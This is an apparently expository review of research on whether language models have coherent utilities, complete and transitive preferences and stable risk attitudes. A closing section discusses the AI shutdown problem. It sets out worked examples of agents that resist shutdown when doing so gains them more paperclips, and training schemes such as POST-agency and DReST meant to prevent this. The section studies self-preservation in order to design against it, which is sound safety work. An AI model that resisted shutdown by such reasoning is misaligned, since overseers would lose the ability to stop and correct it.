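Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, to test whether models' choices fit expected utility. They fitted a utility to each lottery as a whole, then compared it with the average utility of its prizes. For example, if $100 had a fitted utility of 1.2 and $0 had −0.8, the lottery should have a utility of 0.2. The average difference between the two utilities was smaller for larger models.

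They found a similar trend for lotteries whose probabilities the question didn't state, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. The utility of that outcome should be the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by their chances. The error for these lotteries had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that the paper uses to compare the models' capabilities.

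The test assumes that the noise scale matches the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. As in the traveller's case, the two can differ even for an agent that satisfies all four axioms, so an error doesn't show that a model violates expected utility. An error close to zero would be stronger evidence, since it would support both expected utility and the assumption about noise.

The errors for lotteries could shrink with model size just because larger models answer more consistently, which makes all of their fitted utilities more accurate. A better test would vary the probability in a gamble until the model switches its choice, then check whether the resulting utilities predict its switching points in other gambles. The models tested are also old. The most capable ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

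### Which results need a cardinal scale?

Some of the study's best-known results don't depend on the noise scale. To compare how a model values different goods, Mazeika and colleagues asked about varying quantities of each good and fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity, and a and b differ between goods. The exchange rate between two goods comes from finding quantities with equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one life in Japan. Utilities that are equal remain equal under any increasing transformation, so this result needs only a ranking, plus the curve to fill in between the quantities tested.

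However, the exchange rate between two goods can depend heavily on the curve. Suppose the utility of N units is ln(N) for one good and 2·ln(N) for another. Then 100 units of the first are worth 10 of the second, but 10,000 units of the first are worth 100 of the second. The exchange rate rises from 10 to 100 units of the first good per unit of the second.

A logarithmic curve on the noise scale also doesn't show how a model would gamble. If the curve were also a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the model would be indifferent between saving 100 lives for certain and a coin toss between saving 10 and saving 1,000, although the toss saves 505 on average. We can't tell from exchange rates alone whether the model would be indifferent.

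| Result | What the study compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting held-out choices | Which of two outcomes has the higher utility | A ranking |
| Exchange rates | Quantities with equal utility | A ranking and the fitted curve |
| Free-form decisions | Whether the model names the option with the highest utility | A ranking |
| Delayed payments | The later sum that matches $1,000 now | A ranking, but discount rates also require a utility for money |
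| Expected utility | A lottery's utility and the average utility of its prizes | A cardinal scale |
| Valuing things as means | A situation's utility and the average utility of what it leads to | A cardinal scale |
| Opposition to changed values | The utility gap that a change of preference would reverse | A cardinal scale |

For delayed payments, the study assumes that doubling a sum doubles its value. If $2,000 in a year is worth the same as $1,000 now, the implied discount factor is 0.5. With square-root utility, it would be 0.71.

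The test of whether models value things as means is also a test of expected utility. Suppose a good ending has a utility of 1 and a bad one 0. An agent that cares only about the endings should value a starting situation that leads to the good ending 70% of the time at 0.7, and one that does so 20% of the time at 0.2. The utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern than those of smaller models. They fitted much worse when Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

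### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster measured attitudes to risk more directly, using their twelve models' choices between investment portfolios. They described each portfolio by its expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, both in percent. For the seven models with public weights they read the logits, and for the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly relied on repeated answers. None of the models reasoned before choosing. Buchanan and Foster then fitted the utility function

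V = μ − β·(σ² + μ²).

The term in brackets is the average squared return, so V is the expected value of x − βx², where x is the return. A positive β means the model is risk-averse.

All twelve estimates of β were positive, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. The squared terms are 1,000 and 125, so the model should take the riskier portfolio if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. By this calculation, eight of the twelve models would take the riskier portfolio and four the safer one.

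The estimates come from pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected to measure β precisely. For the models with public weights, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in logit gaps on these pairs, but only 48% to 71% on randomly selected pairs. Switching to random pairs changed the estimates of β by at most about 12%, but it raised κ, which converts utility into logits and should be constant, by 7% to 47%. So the formula seems to describe how these models trade return against risk better than it describes how strongly they prefer one portfolio to another.

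The logits showed that the strength of the models' preferences shifted with the order of the options and with the addition of an inferior third portfolio. The order also changed some of their choices. On pairs with a real trade-off, the models with public weights chose the same position in both orders, and therefore a different portfolio each time, in 14% of cases. This rose to 42% when the portfolios were about equally good, and fell to zero when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. Mazeika and colleagues had found that position effects become rarer in larger models, but newer models still show them when the options are equally good.

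Rewording the question could change the estimated risk aversion as much as switching models. The table gives β for the four models that Buchanan and Foster also tested with written reasoning.

| Model | Main wording | Compact wording | Neutral wording | Main task, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
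| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

Llama 3.1 would choose the safer portfolio in the example above under the main wording, but under the compact wording it would be almost neutral towards risk and choose the riskier one. Qwen 3 was much more stable across wordings.

Developers can also set a model's attitude to risk through training. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) so that its logit gaps would match the utility differences for a chosen β. They also penalised the model for favouring a position or reacting to an inferior third option. For target β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates on new pairs were 0.000087 and 0.00456. These errors are larger than the reported standard errors would suggest, but they would rarely change a choice. Training also nearly removed the preference for one position when both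 portfolios were the same.

The result shows that the method can recover a utility function when one exists, but not that the original models had one, because the training also pushed the model towards the kind of consistency that the method assumes.

### Models that reason before choosing

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found little risk aversion in models that reason before answering. The models chose between a guaranteed sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with one prize, such as $100 for certain or a 70% chance of $150. The chance of winning ranged from 30% to 70%, and the gamble's average value ranged from 15% below the guaranteed sum to 15% above it. These questions didn't tell the models what to aim for.

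With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the guaranteed sum to the gamble once the gamble's average value was higher. Someone with square-root utility would have refused every gamble in the set. They would need a prize of at least $204 to choose a 70% chance of winning it over a guaranteed $100, and the largest prize at those odds was about $164. Without reasoning, models often responded so weakly to the average values that their choice curves were nearly flat, which means these models weren't consistently cautious.

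Tak and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-4B's utility for money is close to a straight line and that it takes probabilities almost at face value. But switching points in gambles with a single prize can't establish both. A model with square-root utility would switch at the same points if it weighted each probability by its square root. For a 70% chance of $142.86 against a certain $100,

√0.7 × √142.86 = 10 = √100.

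Gambles with two prizes above zero would help distinguish the two explanations, as the trade-off method does for people. If we assume expected utility, only the straight-line utility function fits. Either way, the model chooses between these gambles by their average value.

The study also tested the axioms directly, and models that reasoned scored better. However, its questions about continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and calculates averages correctly will satisfy both axioms. The scores therefore measure calculation more than they measure what the model prefers without instructions.

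Other results fit a stable utility function less well. The models tended to name a lower price for selling an item such as a mug than for buying one, the reverse of the usual human pattern. An agent that acted on such prices could buy a mug and then sell it for less than it paid. Qwen3-4B also required less compensation for waiting when the delay was longer, although the larger Qwen3-8B did not.

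Most of the models nearly always chose to bet on an urn with a known 50% chance rather than on one with unknown contents. This need not violate expected utility, because an agent that thinks the two colours are equally likely in the unknown urn would be indifferent between the bets and might always pick the known urn. Slightly raising the prize for the unknown urn would show whether the model prefers the known one or is indifferent.

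### Reasoning, task or wording?

Reasoning clearly affected choices in Tak and colleagues' task, where the same models faced the same gambles with and without it. It seems to make models much more sensitive to the numbers. Written reasoning had a similar effect on portfolio choices, where it increased κ in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested, but it also made the position effects larger. It raised risk aversion in two of the models and lowered it in the other two. All four were still risk averse, so reasoning by itself doesn't make models neutral towards risk.

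Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Buchanan and Foster found it slightly more risk averse with written reasoning than without, while Tak and colleagues report that models using their thinking mode typically had nearly linear utility. Written reasoning and thinking mode may differ, but the task probably explains part of the contrast. The obvious way to evaluate a gamble with one prize and a stated chance is to calculate its expected value, whereas a portfolio question already gives the expected return and adds a measure of risk, which suggests that the risk should count.

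The two results could come from the same utility function. Suppose the portfolio is all of an agent's wealth and the agent has logarithmic utility, as Bernoulli proposed. For moderate returns, ln(1 + x/100) is close to (x − 0.005x²)/100, so β should be about 0.005, which is within the range that Buchanan and Foster found. If this agent has $100,000, it would give up only about two cents of average value to get a certain $100 instead of a 70% chance of $142.86. It would look risk-averse when choosing portfolios and risk-neutral in Tak and colleagues' gambles, as Rabin's argument predicts for anyone who applies expected utility to total wealth.

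There is no direct evidence that the models treat the questions this way, and a language model has no wealth of its own unless the prompt gives it some. The models' choices also change with the wording of the prompt, which counts against a single fixed utility function. In Tak and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B refused nearly every gamble when prompted to act afraid, but when prompted to act angry it accepted some gambles worth less on average than the guaranteed sum.

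An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model both tasks, with and without reasoning, and describing the portfolios as lotteries over final wealth. It should also include stronger models, since Qwen3-4B has only four billion parameters and none of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026.

### Do stated preferences predict behaviour?

When a model answers "A" or "B", it is only stating a preference. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the fitted utilities still failed to predict many decisions. Some of these may have been between options the model valued almost equally.

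Changing a model's stated preferences doesn't guarantee that its decisions will change to match. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to answer forced choices like a simulated assembly of citizens. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of open-ended questions on which it named its own highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

A model's reasoning may not match its answer. In one example, Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because it could not receive money, but then chose the $30.

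*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether preferences measured in simple choices predict behaviour in games. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, took 15 tests of how they weigh their own gains against other people's gains, inequality and the environment. The models also played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt described.

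In one game, for example, each player receives 10 tokens per round and can contribute some of them to a common fund. Each token contributed increases the players' combined earnings but costs the contributor more than it returns to them. A model that contributes little may not care about its partner, but it may also be failing to plan ahead, repeating its last move or choosing carelessly. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences together with these tendencies. Their utility function is

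U = m·[(1 − a)·own + a·partner] − q·|own − partner| + e·environment,

divided by a constant. Here "own" and "partner" are the two players' earnings, m is the weight on money, a is the partner's share of that weight, q is the weight on inequality and e is the weight on the environment.

When the prompt gave no instructions about what to value, a was about one half in the simple tests for all three models, so a token for the partner counted as much as a token for the model itself. In the games, a was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was also lower. In the final round, where planning ahead no longer matters, the models earned more for themselves than their answers in the simple tests predicted. But preferences and decision tendencies fitted in one game did help predict choices in the others.

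This is evidence that the models' behaviour has some stable structure that simple tests don't measure well. A simple test may imply that the model should be generous, while a game may imply that it should try to win. Telling models what to value brought the results from the two settings closer together, though not consistently. When models were told to care only about the environment, the average estimate of e was 0.95 in the simple tests and 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about sharing a limited resource.

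The utility function that Abels and colleagues use also assumes that, apart from its effect on inequality, each extra unit of money is worth the same to the model. This could distort the results of the shared-loss game, where players who contribute too little risk losing tokens. A risk-averse model would contribute more to avoid the loss. Contributions in that game also help the environment, so risk aversion could raise the estimated environmental weight. Without instructions, all three models did have higher environmental weights in that game than in the shared-resource game. Measuring each model's risk aversion with lotteries over the same tokens would show how much of this difference comes from risk aversion.

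## Have language models been shown to have complete and transitive preferences?

Language models score highly for completeness in several studies, but the tests mostly measure how decisively or obediently a model answers, and an agent with preferential gaps could pass them. The evidence for transitivity is somewhat better. Cycles are rare among large samples of unrelated outcomes and in choices between portfolios, but more common in moral questions, where averaging over different versions of a question can hide them.

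### Three measures of completeness

Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. They average a model's confidence in picking one outcome over another across different versions of the same question, and find that larger models are more decisive. But completeness allows indifference, so an agent that was exactly indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and the lowest possible score. An agent with many gaps in its preferences would get the highest score if it settled each gap the same way every time, for instance by always following one of its utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive answers could be "merely random arrangements".

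Buchanan and Foster define their completeness index as

C = the sum of P(i) over the labels i on the menu,

where P(i) is the probability that the model's next token is label i. Where they couldn't see the probabilities, they generally used the share of answers that were valid labels. Ten of the twelve models scored above 0.96. The lowest score was 0.758, for Llama 3.1 (70B), which put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Such a token can be as trivial as an asterisk that puts the answer in bold. A model that tossed a coin between "A" and "B" would score 1, and so would a model that always answered "A". The index therefore measures whether a model keeps to the menu, as Buchanan and Foster make clear, and reveals nothing about whether it can rank what is on it.

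Tak and colleagues' questionnaire is closer to the completeness axiom because it allows the answer "Indifferent". They ask each question twice, with the options in both orders, and score the model by the share of questions it answers the same way both times. Answers such as "incomparable" count as violations. But the prompt allows only "A", "B" or "Indifferent", so a model has to disobey it to report a gap in its preferences. A model with such a gap could presumably pass by answering "Indifferent" twice, while a model that is exactly indifferent would fail if it picked whichever option came first.

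Models that reasoned before answering did better on these questions, but their reasoning doesn't always describe indifference. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B $105 tomorrow or $100 today, it reasoned that the answer depended on an interest rate the question didn't state. It wrote several times that it was not certain, then answered "Indifferent". If it found the two sums equally good, it should take $106 tomorrow over $100 today, whereas if it was undecided, the extra dollar might not change its answer.

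### One car and three prices

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes choose the same letter regardless of the order of the options. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, choosing whichever came first. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000.

They conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and expressed this by always picking "A". Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to do the same with "B". As further evidence, they report that averaging the answers over both orders made the utilities fit the choices better across many models.

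GPT-4o's answers at the three prices fit a gap in its preferences equally well. Suppose it has a set of utility functions that value the car at anywhere from $2,000 to $8,000, and it picks the first option whenever they disagree. It would then give the same answers at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000. The published answers show only that it stops preferring the car somewhere from $1,000 to $3,000 and starts preferring the money somewhere from $3,000 to $10,000. Under exact indifference, both changes happen at $3,000, and the model should choose $3,100 over the car whichever option is listed first. Testing smaller price steps would show whether it does.

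Exact indifference at $3,000 would also be a surprising coincidence. An agent with complete preferences is indifferent between the car and the money at only one price, and an experimenter who tries a round number is unlikely to pick that price. The order effect at $3,000 therefore suggests that the effect occurs across a range of prices.

However, a range does not prove a gap. Suppose the model values the car at exactly $5,000 but adds $3,000 to the value of whichever option comes first. When the money comes first, it will take any sum above $2,000, and when the car comes first, it will take the car over any sum below $8,000. Between those prices it answers "A" in both orders, just like the agent with a gap.

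Averaging removes the effect of position, so it should improve the fit whether that effect comes from indifference, a gap in preferences or a constant bias towards the first option. The better fit therefore doesn't show which of these is the cause either.

### How averaging turns a gap into a tie

Suppose an experimenter asks a language model to choose between the car and $3,000 ten times in each order, and it always answers "A". Each option is chosen ten times, so the experimenter records a 50% chance of choosing either, and Thurstone's model gives them equal average utility. The recorded percentage doesn't show that position determined every answer.

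If the model has a gap from $2,000 to $8,000, the same thing happens at $2,500 and at $7,500. The car now appears to tie with both sums, even though the model surely prefers the larger one, so no single utility for the car can equal the utilities of both. The version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues use can hide this conflict by giving the car an intermediate utility and a lot of noise, which keeps the predicted probabilities fairly close to 50% over a wide range of prices. The fitted utilities would then make the language model look unreliable about the car when it had followed a simple rule.

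Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent may have preferential gaps, which would appear as missing links between options in its network of preferences. But their method forces a choice between the two options in each pair, so every pair tested gets a link.

### Letting models decline to choose

Models often give a neutral answer when they can. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) retested the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They had the model compare the same countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The four-point scale again produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o answered "No preference" for every pair.

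Khan and colleagues conclude that the model values the lives equally when it is allowed to answer "No preference". But that answer could also reflect a gap in the model's preferences, or a trained reluctance to rank people by nationality. An experimenter could test this by offering a choice between saving eleven people in one country and ten in another. A model that valued the lives equally would save the eleven, so equal value could not explain a "No preference" answer.

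*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs, and allowed two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of these questions. Some models, including Qwen3-8B, mostly answered "Depends".

An answer of "Depends" doesn't always show a gap in preferences. Someone with complete preferences over real situations could still refuse to rank privacy against truthfulness in general, because the question doesn't say how much of each is at stake. Mahajan and colleagues also used detailed dilemmas, where this explanation is weaker. Some models still gave neutral answers to nearly all of them, while the Llama models mostly chose a side.

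The study also suggests that forced answers mix real preferences with arbitrary picks. When Llama 3.1 (405B) had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, its two rankings of the values had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions and Mahajan and colleagues excluded those answers. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained to rank the values reliably.

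### Seven small improvements

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, come close to applying the sweetening test. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They asked language models to choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, reversing the order of the two options for half of the trials.

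When the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one between 90.8% and 99.4% of the time. But when they chose between an outcome and a fixed alternative, the share of choices going to the outcome often fell at some point as the outcome improved. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, with no such fall in 80.1% of its seven-step series. GPT-5.4 Nano had no such fall in 25.3% of its series without reasoning and 58.2% with it.

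Ajayi and colleagues treat these reversals as intransitive preferences. If a model picks x over y, prefers the improved x⁺ to x, and then picks y over x⁺, its picks form a cycle. But an agent with transitive preferences and a gap can make the same picks, because it has no preference between y and either version of x and may pick either option in each comparison. Noise can also cause reversals, and a single drop from 10 picks out of 20 to 9 is enough to fail a series.

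Opus 4.6 also produced a result that looks like a gap. It ranked the seven versions almost perfectly, yet on average it chose each version over the alternatives about equally often. Strong preferences could also explain this, because if the model considers an alternative far better or far worse than all seven versions, improving the outcome won't change its choice. Ajayi and colleagues report that most individual comparisons were lopsided, but forced choices can't show whether this reflects strong preferences or gaps that the model always settles in the same way.

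The models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training data contain more disagreement about personal freedom and religion. Incomplete preferences might also be expected on those topics, but the comparison uses three outcomes about personal freedom, one about religion and four about life and species.

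### A test that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could adapt the traveller's test to the example of the car:

1. Allow "exactly equal" and "can't rank them" as separate answers, and ask in both orders, in separate conversations and with several wordings.
2. Raise the sum from $1,000 to $10,000 in steps of $250. At sums where the model has no preference, also improve the car slightly, for example by adding a full tank of fuel, so that the sweetening test runs in both directions.
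3. Offer $3,000 against $3,250 in both orders. A model that gives the first option a boost worth thousands of dollars will sometimes take the smaller sum. A model with a gap between money and cars won't.
4. Replace the sums with gambles between $10,000 and $1,000, and repeat the test with a coin toss that gives either the car or $1,000.

The last step works because halving the chance of getting the car halves a gap but should not change a constant bias. In this example, $1,000 has a utility of 0 and $10,000 has a utility of 1. One model has a gap, with utilities for the car from 0.3 to 0.6, and picks the first option when it has no preference. The other values the car at exactly 0.45 and adds 0.15 to the utility of whichever option comes first. The table shows the chances of $10,000 at which each model's answer depends on the order of the options.

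| Explanation | Gamble against the car | Gamble against a coin toss for the car or $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | 45% only | 22.5% only |
| Gap | 30% to 60% | 15% to 30% |
| Bias towards the first option | 30% to 60% | 7.5% to 37.5% |

The two models give identical answers about the car but different answers about the coin toss. This assumes that the model handles both kinds of gamble equally well. If it handles the coin toss less well, the order may affect its answers over a wider range, and a gap could be mistaken for a bias.

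### How often do models' choices form cycles?

In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the largest models' preferences formed cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. But the outcomes are so varied that most random triples will have an obvious order. A random sample would seldom contain a series like Tversky's gambles, in which small steps add up to a large difference.

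Buchanan and Foster tested triples of portfolios. They scored a triple only if the first two comparisons implied an answer to the third, so a model that chose at random would score about 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, and the other eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1. Both studies combined the answers from the two orders before looking for cycles, so they would miss cycles that appear in only one order.

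Other tests showed more inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that seven open-weight models violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than a single noisy ranking could explain. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it picks x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The violations remained even with fixed wording and order.

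Choices can violate this condition without forming a cycle if the noise is larger for some options than for others, as Mazeika and colleagues' model allows. But some of the violations were cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose who should die in a car accident, it usually chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. No utilities with independent, normally distributed noise can produce that pattern.

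The study's explanation is that a model switches between several consistent rankings, like the professor whose favourite meeting place depended on the day. These rankings need not represent different values. When OLMo 3 (7B) was asked which of two American cities has more people, it took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe its answers, although only one ranking is correct. At least some of the inconsistency therefore comes from poor knowledge or changing guesses.

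### Seven moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The comparisons covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity, at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets for each model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the first token, without letting the models reason, and tested every set in three ways.

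| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| The more likely answer in each pair always fits a single ranking | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| The same, with a probability of at least 90% in every pair | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| A mixture of rankings can explain the probabilities | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The 60% figure is much higher than chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, so there are about 2.1 million possible patterns of answers, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. Random answers would fit a ranking in about one set out of 416.

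The result is also less at odds with Mazeika and colleagues' 1% than it seems, because a low rate of cycles per triple can make many sets fail. Each set contains 35 triples and fails if even one is a cycle. If cycles occurred independently, a rate of about 1.5% per triple would make 40% of the sets fail. Cycles tend to occur together, so the true rate was probably higher.

A model with complete and transitive preferences could still fail the second test, because answering 50–50 counts as a failure even when the model finds two violations equally bad. GPT-5.2 passed the test on six of its 12 sets, and the other four models passed on only two sets between them.

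The order of the two violations in each pair mattered a great deal. Swapping them in every pair changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases, and almost reversed one of Grok's rankings. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the first and the third test, with similar rankings. Gemini's averaged answers passed the third test, though none of its individual sets did. The fifth model, Llama 4, still had cycles in 11 of the 35 triples after averaging, compared with about nine expected from random choices.

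Averaging can therefore create a ranking that a model doesn't follow in any single version of the questions. The same concern applies to Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities, though they found that these stayed similar when the wording changed. Both results can hold if models rank very different outcomes reliably but their answers to close comparisons depend on order or wording.

### Filling gaps in other people's preferences

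Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of other people's preferences and asked questions, some of which the lists did not contain enough information to answer. The models did much worse on these unanswerable questions, often because they made an assumption and treated the result as fact.

Suppose a person ranks four items a, b, c and d from best to worst. This ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have a and d together or b and c together, since the first pair has both the best item and the worst. In cases like this, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

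When the lists gave only some of the comparisons between single items, the models made different mistakes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer when the lists did not support one, sometimes by counting how many other items each item beat. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and report that two items could not be compared when a chain of stated preferences connected them. Adding the answer option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini identify unanswerable questions, but also led Claude to choose that option when the lists gave enough information.

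Missing information is different from a preferential gap, because the person may have an unrecorded preference. An assistant that fills in the answer can be wrong in either case. If a traveller has told it only that she prefers Bangkok to a 60% chance of Cardiff, and prefers an 80% chance of Cardiff to Bangkok, it can't infer how she compares a 70% chance of Cardiff with Bangkok. If it books the 70% gamble and reports this as her preference, an observer who studies the bookings will recover a ranking that came from the assistant.

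## Can AI agents be built with incomplete preferences, and should they be?

Developers can train AI agents to choose at random between a shorter and a longer run, much as an agent with a preferential gap might. In language models, this training also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the willingness to give something up to influence shutdown. The main objection is that such agents will sometimes throw away a great deal of useful work.

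### Why some researchers want gaps

The "shutdown problem" is to design an agent that shuts down when people ask it to, doesn't interfere with their decision, and otherwise does its job well. Theorems by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) and by Elliott Thornley (2024) suggest that this is hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem, in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, stop people from pressing it, or press it. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably stop people from pressing it, and one that prefers what it expects with the button pressed will press it itself.

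Both theorems assume complete preferences. An agent that is exactly indifferent between a shorter and a longer run has no reason to bring about either, but any small improvement to the longer run would make the agent prefer it. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, it can still lack a preference between the two runs after the improvement.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, measured by the time until shutdown. An agent might prefer making five paperclips to four when both trajectories last an hour, but have no preference between any one-hour trajectory and any two-hour trajectory. Unlike the traveller's gap, which ends when the chance of Cardiff reaches 80%, this gap remains however many paperclips the longer trajectory offers.

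Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose each.

### From trajectories to lotteries

An agent that tossed a coin between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley answers that a competent agent never completely rules out any length of time before shutdown. Resisting shutdown only changes the probability of each length, so the agent is choosing between two lotteries with the same possible lengths, and it can have preferences between those.

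Thornley then assumes that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. For example, someone with no preference among five ice-cream flavours won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one. It follows that the agent chooses one lottery over another if it is at least as good at every length and better at some length, a condition Thornley calls Neutrality. He illustrates it with an agent that wants paperclips.

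| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% |

Resisting produces more paperclips on average (1.8 versus 1.2), so an agent that maximised the expected number would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting produces one fewer paperclip at either length.

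When each option is better at a different length, Neutrality gives no answer. With some further assumptions, including the four axioms within each length, Thornley derives a stronger condition. The agent chooses X over Y if

the sum over lengths of uₗ(Xₗ) is greater than the sum over lengths of uₗ(Yₗ),

where Xₗ is what X gives if the run has length l, and uₗ is the expected utility at that length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. Suppose X has a utility of 2 in a short run and 5 in a long one, while Y has a utility of 3 in either. The agent chooses X, by 7 to 6, even if X makes a short run almost certain.

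### Who sets the scales?

This sum adds numbers from two separate utility scales, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit. Moving a zero doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to both options, but changing a unit can. If we multiply the short-run utilities by 3, X scores 6 + 5 = 11 and Y scores 9 + 3 = 12, so the agent chooses Y instead of X, even though its preferences within each length haven't changed. Adding Ann's and Ben's utilities for a shared holiday raised the same problem.

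Thornley fixes the units with choices that involve both lengths, using Ramsey's method of comparing differences. Take an agent that earns money for its user, and offer it two coin tosses:

- $1 in a short run on heads, and nothing in a long run on tails, or
- nothing in a short run on heads, and $1 in a long run on tails.

If the agent is indifferent between the two tosses, an extra dollar counts equally at both lengths. Choosing randomly between them doesn't establish indifference, because the agent might have a preferential gap instead. So the developers must also include the sweetening test in training and teach the agent to always choose the first toss when its $1 becomes $2.

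If the units make short-run utilities count k times as much as long-run ones, the agent acts as if a short run were k times as likely as a long one, whatever it believes about their probabilities. In the example, it chooses X as long as k is below 2.

An observer could recover these scales from the agent's choices, because its preferences between lotteries with the same possible lengths are complete. But the observer would be wrong to assume that the agent maximizes expected utility over whole lotteries, because it violates independence. Suppose lottery X has a 20% chance of a long run and gives a utility of 1 in a short run and 6 in a long run. Lottery Y has an 80% chance of a long run and gives 1 in a short run and 5 in a long run. The agent prefers X. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent gets its chosen lottery or a long run worth only 1. Its average utility in a long run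 is about 1.8 if it chose X and 2.8 if it chose Y, so it chooses Y. The sets of utility functions used to represent ordinary gaps in preferences can't represent both choices.

The same feature could cause trouble in practice. An agent may benefit from arranging in advance to resist shutdown if it gets good news and not otherwise, because this raises its average outcome across long runs. Thornley expects agents to avoid most such arrangements because of the resources they take.

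His argument also requires that the agent lose something by resisting shutdown and get no offsetting gain at any length. Suppose that surviving after resisting would be evidence that the agent is powerful, so it expects 10 paperclips in that case instead of 2. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so with equal units the agent resists. Thornley replies that the agent would put as little effort as possible into resisting, since effort reduces the number of paperclips at every length, and that people could easily stop it.

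### A reward for varying the length

An ordinary reward function gives an agent no reason to choose at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) introduced one that does, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same environment many times in a row. For each coin it collects, the reward is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) · c/m.

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m removes the advantage that long runs get from having more coins. The index i is the number of the current run, n is the number of earlier runs of the chosen length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

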